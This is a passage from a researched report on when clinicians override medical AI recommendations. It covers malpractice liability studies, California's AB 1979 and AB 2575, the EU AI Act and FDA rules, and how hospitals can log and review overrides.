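| **She overrides it** | A patient with sepsis goes untreated, and the log shows that she dismissed a warning | The patient avoids harm and has nothing to sue over, but her employer may still ask why she departed from the protocol |

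Patients come to harm when Dr Hale follows wrong AI advice or overrides right advice, and she would find the first easier to defend. She can point out that the hospital bought the software and wrote the protocol. If she overrides right advice, the patient's lawyer has a record of the warning and the exact time she closed it. A correct override gives her no legal benefit, because the harm it prevented never happened.

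Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors who keep to standard care are generally safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something unusual. On that view, the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients lose the benefit of good advice that departs from standard care.

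### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

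When the AI recommended standard care, jurors in the experiment judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. The second finding goes against Price and colleagues' prediction, since the jurors did not seem to punish doctors for departing from standard care on an AI's advice. They judged doctors least harshly for following an AI recommendation to give standard care.

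In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but participants heard different things about the AI. Some also learned how often the AI's positive or negative results were wrong.

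| What participants heard | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist's case far more than agreeing with a mistaken one helped it. When the radiologist missed a problem the AI had found, the share of participants siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only six and two points lower, and those differences could be due to chance.

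Jurors may be fair in holding an AI's finding against the radiologist, because if software detected the bleed on the scan, a careful person might have seen it too. But this inference is weak if the software also flags many healthy scans, and participants who learned the error rate seem to have understood this. Learning it cut the share siding with the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed case. The drop in the cancer case was under six points, which is too small to be sure of with roughly 136 people in each group.

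A hospital that measured its AI's error rate could help its doctors in court. If a lawyer asked a doctor why she ignored a sepsis warning, evidence that 88% of such warnings were false would help her more than a general remark that computers make mistakes.

### How liability rewards agreement

Fear of a lawsuit gives a radiologist the same incentive to comply with an AI that fear of discipline gave the nurse Melissa Beebe. If the radiologist accepts a flag she thinks is false, the patient probably has an unnecessary scan, and few people sue over that. If she overrides the flag and is wrong, she has missed an abnormality and there is a record of the AI's warning.

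The incentive to agree with the AI is weaker when it finds nothing. A radiologist who spots a possible bleed that the software missed has little legal reason to leave it out of her report, because making the same mistake as the AI would protect her only slightly, if at all. Bernstein and colleagues' results therefore suggest that radiologists face more pressure to accept the AI's positive findings than to agree with it in general, which would probably lead to extra tests and treatment.

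*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines how much the threat of a lawsuit changes care, though it does not cover AI. US service members treated at military hospitals could not sue over their care, while their relatives generally could. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. An effect of that size would matter across a health system but leaves most decisions unchanged.

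Drug alerts also suggest that fear of liability has a limited effect on clinicians. They override about four in five drug-interaction warnings, even though each override can leave a record that a lawyer could find. They may think the warnings are wrong too often to matter to a jury, or they may not think about juries while prescribing.

The mock-juror experiments probably exaggerate what happens in practice. Participants read short case descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims end without a verdict. None of the experiments tested whether doctors who knew the results would override less. The results still give doctors reasonable grounds to expect more legal trouble after wrongly overriding an AI than after wrongly agreeing with it.

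### California's two bills

In 2026, California's legislature passed two bills on clinicians' freedom to disagree with AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on September 30. GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, provides the text of both bills (*AB 1979*, 2026; *AB 2575*, 2026).

| Matter | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
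|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' judgement | Health facilities and practices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians keep the ability to exercise it | Declares that workers in direct patient care should be free to use it |
| AI acting alone | Facilities may not let AI perform functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or direct unlicensed staff in performing them | No provision |
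| Retaliation | No provision | Employers may not retaliate against a worker based solely on overriding or relying on AI |
| Blaming the clinician in court | No provision | Developers and deployers may not argue that a failure to override the AI cut off their own liability |
| Enforcement | Medical boards deal with violations by physicians; licensing boards can seek injunctions against unlicensed practice | Workers can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and issue citations |

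Both bills define clinical decision support as an AI system, which probably excludes many drug alerts that run on fixed rules. An early draft of AB 2575 covered such rules, and a coalition of opponents complained that it would burden "basic medication safety alerts", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

### AB 1979 and the ability to judge

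AB 1979 was originally stricter. The April version, which the Medical Board of California also analysed, required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output.

Hospitals objected to the word "ensure" in California's AB 1979. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, written for the California Hospital Association, argued that the bill would make an institution legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The legislature then changed the duty to one of taking "reasonable steps" and required only that clinicians retain the ability to exercise judgement. The association dropped its opposition, and its bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, lists its final position as neutral.

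Farouk had a point, because a hospital can't make Dr Hale think. It can decide whether she needs a consultant's approval, how many wards she covers and which boxes start ticked, and the final wording suits those decisions better. But under that wording, a hospital may well comply with the law even if a doctor countersigns every recommendation without reading it, because she has kept the ability to judge.

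Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, had cited evidence that having a human involved is not enough. In the 2023 survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they saw predictions from a biased model. Those clinicians were free to ignore the model, so a law preserving their ability to disagree would not have helped them much.

Its enforcement provisions are also limited. They cover violations by physicians and cases in which AI in effect practises medicine without a licence. Neither provision clearly applies to a hospital that merely makes overriding difficult. The law leaves regulators' existing powers intact, but it creates no complaints procedure for a nurse who thinks her hospital has failed to take reasonable steps.

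It also leaves "reasonable steps" undefined. A regulator might require a hospital to let nurses depart from an AI-triggered protocol, or might decide that a telephone number for the on-call physician is enough. The first reading would have helped Adam Hart, who refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient, much more than the second. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so nobody yet knows which reading regulators will adopt.

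### AB 2575 and retaliation

AB 2575 dealt more directly with what happens after an override. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, its author, told Capitol Weekly that health workers faced a "double bind" in which they could follow the AI and take the blame when it was wrong, or override it and risk retaliation. The bill would have protected them whether they relied on the AI or overrode it.

The protection had large exceptions. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies. The drafters excluded policies that required workers to accept an AI's output or forbade them to override it, because a hospital could otherwise have used such a policy to remove the protection.

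If Beebe had refused to draw her patient's blood and her hospital had disciplined her, the hospital could not have defended itself under AB 2575 by citing a rule that nurses must obey every sepsis alert. It could have argued that a careful nurse would have tested a patient with leukaemia. The dispute would then have been about her care of the patient.

The word "solely" would have left employers another loophole, because a manager annoyed by an override could often find a second complaint, such as late paperwork. The Labor Commissioner could have considered evidence about the employer's real reasons, but a worker with any blemish on their record would have had a harder case.

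Hospitals thought Assembly Bill 2575 protected workers too much. In the California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575*, they warned that the bill would prevent them from taking corrective action when a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate safety alert and a patient was harmed. In an August letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a coalition of opponents maintained that clinicians already have full oversight of care.

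The warning about corrective action applies only partly to the final text. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for ignoring an alert that any careful nurse would have followed, because nurses still had to meet the standard of care, but it could not have punished a reasonable override just because the AI turned out to be right. It is less clear whether the hospital could have required extra training after such an override, since the bill did not define retaliation.

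A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, shared the hospitals' concern about an earlier draft. It noted in April that the wording might shield employees from professional accountability and place it all on the employer. The legislature added the word "solely" and the exception for the standard of care later that month.

The California Medical Association and the California Radiological Society joined hospitals, insurers and technology companies in opposing the bill, although it would have protected physicians. Their coalition argued that the April version would overload clinicians with disclosures, create "perverse liability incentives" and weaken oversight of the quality of care. Doctors often sit on the committees that review colleagues' mistakes, and many run practices that employ nurses, so their interests differ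 from those of the nurses who sponsored the bill.

The bill no longer included the disclosure requirements when it reached the governor. An earlier draft, published by the news organisation CalMatters, would have let clinicians request a list of the AI systems used at their workplace and a summary of how each one generates its output. A nurse in Beebe's position, who could not tell why the algorithm had flagged her patient, might have found this information more useful than protection from retaliation.

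### Blaming the clinician in court

The liability clause of AB 2575 concerned a defence called superseding cause. A defendant who uses it concedes wrongdoing, at least for the sake of argument, but claims that a later event was important enough to end the defendant's responsibility. If the fluid harmed Dr Hale's patient, the manufacturer might say that it was no longer responsible for its mistaken recommendation once a doctor had failed to untick the box.

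California already bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred them from escaping liability by blaming the clinician who failed to override the AI. Because the bill was vetoed, a company can still try that defense.

Under the clause, companies could still have argued that clinicians were partly to blame, and presented evidence of other people's fault and of their own warnings and disclaimers. Suppose a jury put the damages at $1 million and found Dr Hale 70% at fault and the manufacturer 30%. If each paid only their own share, the manufacturer would owe $300,000. If a superseding-cause defence succeeded, the manufacturer would owe nothing.

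It's unclear how many cases the clause would have changed. Courts usually reject the defence when the later mistake was foreseeable, and research on automation bias makes a clinician's failure to override very foreseeable. The clause might have mattered more in settlement talks, where even a weak defence can reduce the amount paid.

The clause would not have prevented a patient from suing the clinician for malpractice, because it exempted such lawsuits against licensed people who provide direct care. Dr Hale's own liability exposure would therefore have stayed much the same. The most she could have hoped for from the clause was that other defendants would find it harder to leave the case.

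### The veto

Nurses argued for the bills by pointing to their role in catching errors. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and said corporations wanted machines to overrule them.

Newsom objected that AB 2575 would have required the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His veto message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown.

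The bill already partly addressed Newsom's objection about expertise. It did not require the Commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and it said that a ruling on retaliation would not settle a malpractice or licensing case. But if a hospital said it had fired a nurse for dangerous care and the nurse said the real reason was an override, the Commissioner would have struggled to decide who was right without assessing the care. A future bill could meet the objection by having the relevant licensing board advise on clinical questions.

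The Governor of California presented the signed law as enough to let doctors "make the final call" (*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The same announcement describes another new law, which prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. That law would help a nurse who was fired automatically after software flagged her for overriding too often, but not one whose manager read the software's report and then decided to fire her.

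Unions were fairly satisfied with the year overall. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for. Both vetoed bills would have protected health workers.

### Federal law and union contracts

The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would apply a similar idea nationally. It would let clinicians override AI recommendations and protect them from retaliation by their employers. Like the vetoed part of AB 2575, it is mainly a rule for employers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

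Workers can sometimes negotiate similar protection. Healthcare Brew has reported on nurses who are writing rules about AI into their contracts, and the New York State Nurses Association said that the agreements ending its strike in early 2026 included safeguards on AI. These terms are most useful when they give nurses notice of a new system and a say in how the hospital introduces it, because nurses can then object to a bad protocol before anyone has to defy it.

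An older kind of clause, found in most US union contracts, may do more for a nurse who has already overridden an alert. It allows discipline only for "just cause", and a worker can dispute a punishment before an independent arbitrator. The arbitrator can consider whether the nurse acted reasonably, whatever the AI recommended. This protection comes close to what AB 2575 offered, but it doesn't include the word "solely" or involve the Labor Commissioner.

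However, union contracts cover only the people in the bargaining unit, and most US nurses and physicians don't belong to a union. A contract may also fail to reassure the people it covers. Beebe was a union representative, and she still thought she could be disciplined for a wrong override.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and decide not to use the system in a particular case. These requirements concern the interface and the information that comes with it.

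Article 26 requires the deployer, which in medicine is usually a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. A hospital that gave Dr Hale an override button but required a consultant's permission to press it would struggle to argue that she had authority. It could, however, name the consultant as the overseer and so comply on paper, even if the consultant was asleep when Dr Hale needed permission at three in the morning.

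"Support" could be the most valuable word in the article, because it might include enough time to check the AI's recommendations. The article doesn't specify how much time or how many staff are required. Dr Hale has 90 minutes for checks that would take more than seven hours, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that she lacks support. Her hospital could reply that it had trained her and given her a telephone number for questions.

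Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It does not prohibit retaliation against someone who overrides such a system, so a clinician punished for doing so would have to rely mainly on national employment law. Companies that breach the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, which include many European hospitals.

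Neither article yet applies to most medical AI. Both will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028, a year later than the Act originally set. They will apply to systems for triaging emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, from December 2027. Until the relevant date, a European hospital can adopt these practices voluntarily, but nobody can fine it for failing to.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will bring a change in the courts sooner. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. An injured patient could therefore recover full compensation from the maker of a defective sepsis model even if a doctor should have overridden it. This goes further than AB 2575, which would have let the jury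 divide the blame. However, the directive covers manufacturers, not hospitals that only use the software.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The US has no general equivalent of Article 14, but the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support gives manufacturers a reason to show how their software reaches a recommendation. The guidance interprets a 2016 law under which some software for health professionals is not a medical device and so doesn't need the agency's review. To qualify, the software must work with ordinary medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

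For the last condition, the guidance recommends describing in plain language the intended patients, the algorithm's logic, and the data behind it. It also recommends pointing out missing or unexpected patient information. Following that advice could have exposed the fault in the fluid trial's software, which filled in missing vital signs as zeros. If Dr Hale's banner showed that the model had no information on the patient's heart, she would know what to check.

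Her sepsis software would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the decision is too urgent for independent review. The manufacturer could still sell it as a medical device. In 2024, for instance, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Most AI that reads mammograms or other scans is also a device, regardless of what it displays.

The guidance determines which software the FDA reviews, but does not give clinicians a right to override it. A hospital can require nurses to follow the software's recommendations even when the reasons for them are fully explained. The test also requires only that a professional could review the reasoning, not evidence that professionals do. A manufacturer could satisfy it with fluent rationales like those that misled lay people in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues.

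### Evidence that the rules work

No published study shows that any of these laws has led clinicians to override more wrong recommendations. It is too early for such evidence on AB 1979 and the European oversight articles. The FDA's test of independent review is older, but it governs whole products, so it is difficult to find similar hospitals with and without it.

Researchers could find out by comparing overrides in California hospitals before and after January 2027 with those in neighbouring states, if the hospitals gave them access to the records. They would need to know which recommendations were wrong. They would also need to ask staff what they thought the rules were, because UC Davis's stated policy already gave nurses roughly the freedom that AB 1979 promises, yet Beebe still thought she had to comply.

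## Recording and reviewing overrides

A hospital can keep an override log to find out which recommendations were wrong and how staff responded to them. The log records what the AI recommended and what clinicians then did. It should include accepted recommendations too, so that reviewers can compare them with the overrides.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose Dr Hale withholds the fluid and her patient recovers. A useful entry would look something like this:

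| Field | Dr Hale's entry | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | High sepsis risk; cultures, antibiotics and two litres of fluid; the model's version and the measurements it used | Which facts the model lacked |
| First view | Blank, because the banner opened before she had examined him | Whether the advice changed her mind, if she had recorded one |
| Action | Signed for the cultures and antibiotics, removed the fluid | Which part of the advice she rejected |
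| Reason | "Other: heart failure" | Which exception the designers missed |
| Time taken | 12 minutes, including 25 seconds in the override menu | Whether she had time to check, and what the menu cost her |
| Outcome | No bacteria in the cultures; a heart scan showed severe heart failure; home after eight days | Whether the recommendation was right |

Software can fill in most of these fields. Clinicians need to type only the first view and the reason, and a hospital that required more would make overriding harder.

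The time and the outcome are both easy to misread. The twelve minutes might include a phone call about another patient. The man might have survived even if he had been given the fluid, so his recovery doesn't prove that withholding it was right. Before reading the later results, reviewers could judge the recommendation from what staff could have known that night.

### From the bedside to the committee

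A single entry rarely justifies changing a model that affects thousands of patients, but it can prompt a search for similar cases. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer reads "heart failure" in one entry and finds 120 sepsis alerts over six months for patients with signs of heart failure. Doctors withheld the two litres of fluid from 54 patients and gave it to 66. Two physicians review all 120 cases without seeing the doctors' decisions and judge two litres unsafe for 80 patients, of whom 48 did not receive it and 32 did.

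Those 32 patients were the ones the fluid could have harmed, but a committee that reviewed only overrides would not have seen their cases, because they were logged as agreements.

The committee could ask the manufacturer to retrain the model with heart scans, which might take many months. It could raise the risk score at which the banner opens, but then some patients with sepsis would get no alert. Or it could change the protocol so that the fluid starts unticked, with a question about heart failure beside it. The protocol is the best place to start, because a patient can have both sepsis and heart failure, in which case the alert would be correct but two litres of fluid could still be dangerous.

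The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups, publishes a *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. The sepsis version suggests searching automatically for groups of patients in whom a model performs badly, and deciding in advance how far performance may fall before the model needs an update.

After changing the protocol, the committee would return to the log to check that fewer patients with heart failure were getting the fluid and that other patients with sepsis were not waiting longer for it. Somebody should also tell Dr Hale what her entry led to, since staff who never hear back have little incentive to keep typing reasons. The slides for CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) list a template for this kind of follow-up after an AI incident report.

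### Reading an override rate

The same override rate can have several causes, and a hospital needs further data to tell them apart.

| Override rate | Possible cause | What further data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Accurate AI | Reviewers find few errors among accepted recommendations |
| Low | Automation bias | Reviewers find many such errors, and clinicians often abandoned a correct first view |
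| Low | Fear | Reviewers find many such errors, and staff say in confidence that they disagreed |
| High | Inaccurate AI | Reviewers find many errors among all recommendations |
| High | Alert fatigue | Clinicians close alerts within seconds and override right and wrong advice equally often |
| High | Vigilance | Clinicians override much more of the wrong advice than of the right advice |

Some of these causes occur together, since an inaccurate AI can lead one doctor to check its recommendations carefully and another to stop reading them. Reviewing the charts of overridden alerts won't by itself separate these causes, because when nearly every alert is irrelevant, even dismissing alerts without reading them looks correct.

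Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 AI recommendations and override 50, and reviewers judge 40 of the overrides on each ward justified. The reviewers then check 100 randomly chosen acceptances from each ward and find eight errors on ward A and one on ward B. Scaled up to all 950 acceptances, that is about 76 missed errors on ward A and about 10 on ward B. Staff therefore caught roughly a third of the AI's errors on ward A and four-fifths on ward B. The override rate and the share of justified overrides were the same on both wards, so neither measure showed this difference.

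A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and the true number of missed errors on ward A could plausibly be from 40 to 140. At ten minutes a chart, reviewing the overrides and the sample would take 25 hours per ward, so a hospital would probably do it a few times a year for its riskiest tools.

Fear is harder to detect than inaccuracy, because a nurse who follows a recommendation out of fear clicks the same button as one who agrees with it. The software could offer a third choice, "following, but I disagree". Beebe could have chosen it and still followed the protocol, if she trusted the hospital not to hold it against her.

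Even a complete log of recommendations omits patients for whom the AI recommended nothing. In the breast-screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers did worst on cancers that the AI had missed, and a log of its prompts would not include them. Reviewers therefore also need a sample of patients without recommendations.

A change in the override rate is a useful prompt to investigate. CHAI recommends tracking how staff respond to sepsis alerts, because a change in their responses may mean the model is getting worse. This works only if staff are still checking the alerts. If they accept every alert, the model can deteriorate for months while the override rate stays flat.

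### Whether outcomes correct trust

Instead of using reviewers, a hospital might tell doctors how each patient fared and hope they notice when the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a simple version of this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

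At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Drug and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
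| Useless, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, the physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 results. They also thought that the useless drug worked.

In the first experiment, the AI's labels led physicians to give the drug to more of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients than of the 30 others. For that reason alone, at the average treatment rates, about 19 of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others. A physician who compared the two groups would have thought the AI was right. To see the mistake, she had to compare only the patients she had given the drug.

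In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels. The second experiment did not measure this. A hospital therefore can't assume that a survey of staff attitudes toward AI will identify those who defer too much.

The experiments leave several explanations open. The researchers recruited the physicians online, and the physicians had no patient histories and no knowledge of the disease, so relying on the label was a sensible starting point. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The experiments also don't show that the labels' AI source mattered, since no group received the same labels from another source. The team had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based.

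The physicians may also have understood the final question differently. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" groups were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some may have ignored what happened without the drug. That would explain much of the overrating, but not why they thought the drug worked less well in the other group, where the same percentage of treated patients recovered.

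Outcome feedback alone did not correct trust here, even though it was faster and clearer than anything a ward provides. In a hospital, results arrive days later and patients differ in many ways. If everyone with a sepsis alert gets antibiotics, doctors also have no untreated patients for comparison. CHAI describes a way to get a comparison group for false alarms. The software first runs silently, generating alerts that clinicians can't see. The hospital then compares how staff treated patients with false alerts during this period and after the alerts became visible. Any extra antibiotics in the second period would suggest that the alerts were causing unnecessary treatment.

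The physicians saw results one at a time, without a summary. A review committee could produce a table of recovery rates by label and treatment. Such a table might have changed the physicians' minds, but the experiments did not test this.

### Learning or surveillance

A hospital can use the same log to improve its AI or to discipline staff, depending on who reads it. The sepsis committee can learn from Dr Hale's entry, with a code in place of her name, that the protocol is unsafe for some patients with heart failure. But if her head of department sees the entry in a monthly ranking of doctors by override rate, Dr Hale learns to leave the box ticked instead of overriding the recommendation.

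Once the log counts towards performance reviews, staff have reasons to make it less accurate. A doctor could choose "patient declined" because nobody questions that reason, or accept all the orders and then ask the nurse not to hang the fluid. The hospital would lose the information it needed to fix the protocol.

In Amy Edmondson's research, better-led hospital units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report mistakes. A hospital that ranked its units by recorded errors would therefore have penalised the better-led ones. Software can record overrides automatically, without relying on staff to report them, but staff must still give an honest reason. A "following, but I disagree" button would record disagreement only if staff chose to press it.

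If the log is anonymous, nobody can ask Dr Hale what she saw at the bedside or tell her what changed. In a confidential log, a reviewer outside her chain of command knows her name, while managers see only totals. On wards that one doctor covers at night, even the totals may identify the doctor, so the hospital would have to combine several months or departments. The *Right to Override Act*, pending in the U.S. Senate, would bar employers from sharing override data on identifiable clinicians, except in malpractice cases and a few other situations, but would still let them review the AI's performance.

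A doctor who closes every alert within a second may be endangering patients. The confidential reviewer could speak to him first, and refer him to managers only for conduct the hospital had defined in advance as reckless. An honest mistake after a proper examination would stay out of his file.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI recommend in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* that hospitals record AI-related harm and near misses in their internal incident systems and voluntarily share them, in blinded form, with an independent organisation. Other hospitals can then learn about a fault without knowing where it occurred. The blinding keeps outsiders from identifying patients and hospitals, but it would not stop Beebe's manager from finding out that she had filed a report.

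Voluntary reports also can't replace a log, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. They are better for describing an unexpected problem than for measuring how common it is.

### What hospitals monitor

Under the guidance, published in September 2025, hospitals should also keep testing their AI tools after introducing them. They should check the data going into each tool, assess outcomes relevant to its use, and report continuing errors to their leaders and the vendor. Tools that inform decisions about patients need more frequent checks than administrative ones. The list of things to monitor does not include overrides.

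The version of CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for clinical decision support recommends tracking "safety-related overrides", the recommendations that clinicians reject or change because they might cause harm. It sets no target, which is sensible because an override rate can mean many things. However, it advises hospitals to favour corrective actions that make such overrides less frequent, and a hospital could do that by fixing the AI or by discouraging objections. Dr Hale's override might not count unless somebody recognised "other: heart failure" as a safety reason.

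CHAI's tool for rating risk gives an AI system the lowest risk rating for human involvement if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. This is too generous, because in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experts reviewed every image and often went wrong when the AI did. Checking a sample of accepted recommendations would show whether experts were catching the AI's errors.

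In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks to help hospitals apply the guidance. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification that covers how an organisation manages and monitors AI, but not individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

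Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey to which 51% of hospitals responded. Of those using predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know, so about 3% said they did no monitoring.

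These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. The chief information officer usually answered for the hospital, and could answer yes if the hospital had checked a model's accuracy only once after launch. The results cover monitoring in general and don't show how many hospitals review overrides. They also predate the guidance, so practice may have improved since.

Estimates of how many hospitals have the structures to do this work differ widely. In the same survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. CHAI's slides say, without giving a source, that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal framework for governing AI. Many hospitals may have a committee but no written procedure for it to follow.

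Generative AI makes the override log harder to design. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that standard monitoring methods don't transfer easily to these tools, and suggests structured review by clinicians as an early approach. When a doctor discusses a patient with a chatbot, she doesn't formally accept or reject each suggestion, so the hospital would have to save the conversation with her final plan, and a reviewer would have to work out which suggestions she had rejected and which she had never noticed.

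## Whether design or culture has to change first

Suppose a hospital's log shows that doctors keep giving two litres of fluid to patients with heart failure because the sepsis software recommends it. The hospital could redesign the order screen. It could also drop its approval rule, change how consultants treat juniors who disagree, or hire enough staff to examine the patients. It probably can't do all of this at once, and safety researchers disagree about where to start.

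### Design first

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and effort. A forcing function makes a wrong action impossible or very hard, as when the connector on a feeding tube doesn't fit an intravenous line. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, puts forcing functions at the top of its ranking and puts rules, training and appeals to be careful near the bottom. A connector that doesn't fit works just as well when the doctor is tired or new to the hospital. Training wears off, and even 20 hours of it did not fully protect physicians from planted errors in ChatGPT's advice.

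Kostick-Quenet and Gerke applied similar thinking to medical AI in *AI in the Hands of Imperfect Users* (2022). They argued that developers had worked on bias in algorithms while neglecting the biases of the people who use them. They proposed building nudges into the interface, which would steer people towards more reflective decisions without removing any option.

Advocates of changing design first can argue that new routines change attitudes. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened a California car factory known for absenteeism and poor quality, and rehired most of its former workers. Any worker who saw a problem could now pull a cord to call for help, and the assembly line would stop if nobody fixed the problem in time. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, argued in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the company first changed what people did, and their attitudes followed.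 Pulling the cord is a lot like overriding an AI, but the workers got much more than the cord. Team leaders came to help when someone pulled it, and the company had committed itself to avoiding layoffs.

A small study of clinicians offers some support for starting with design. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Those who could use a language model however they liked mostly looked things up and searched its answers for confirmation. Five others had to write a note to a specialist and then give it to the AI, and they engaged with its answers more deeply even though nothing about their employers had changed. However, the researchers did not measure whether these clinicians rejected more bad advice, and five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

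The engineers' ranking also supports software less than it first appears to. It works best when everybody knows the right action in advance, and no design can guarantee good judgement. A screen can make Dr Hale answer a question about heart failure, but it can't make her examine the patient first. *RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guidance on investigating medical errors, puts visible involvement by leaders in its strongest group of remedies, alongside forcing functions. Software changes and lighter workloads are in the middle group. The weakest group contains training and warnings, which include most AI alerts.

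### Culture first

The argument for changing culture first is that a hospital's leaders control the design. They buy the software, choose which boxes are ticked by default, write the protocol and decide what happens to a nurse who departs from it. Leaders who don't want disagreement are unlikely to pay for a screen that makes it easier. If they get one anyway, an approval rule or the fear of punishment can stop staff from using it.

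Pronovost led a project in Michigan's intensive-care units to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of use to zero within three months, and journalists credited a simple checklist. In *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009), Bosk, Dixon-Woods, Goeschel and Pronovost himself objected that a checklist is a technical fix, whereas getting people to work differently is a social problem. The Michigan units had also authorised staff to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and without that authority a nurse with the same checklist could only have recorded the mistake.

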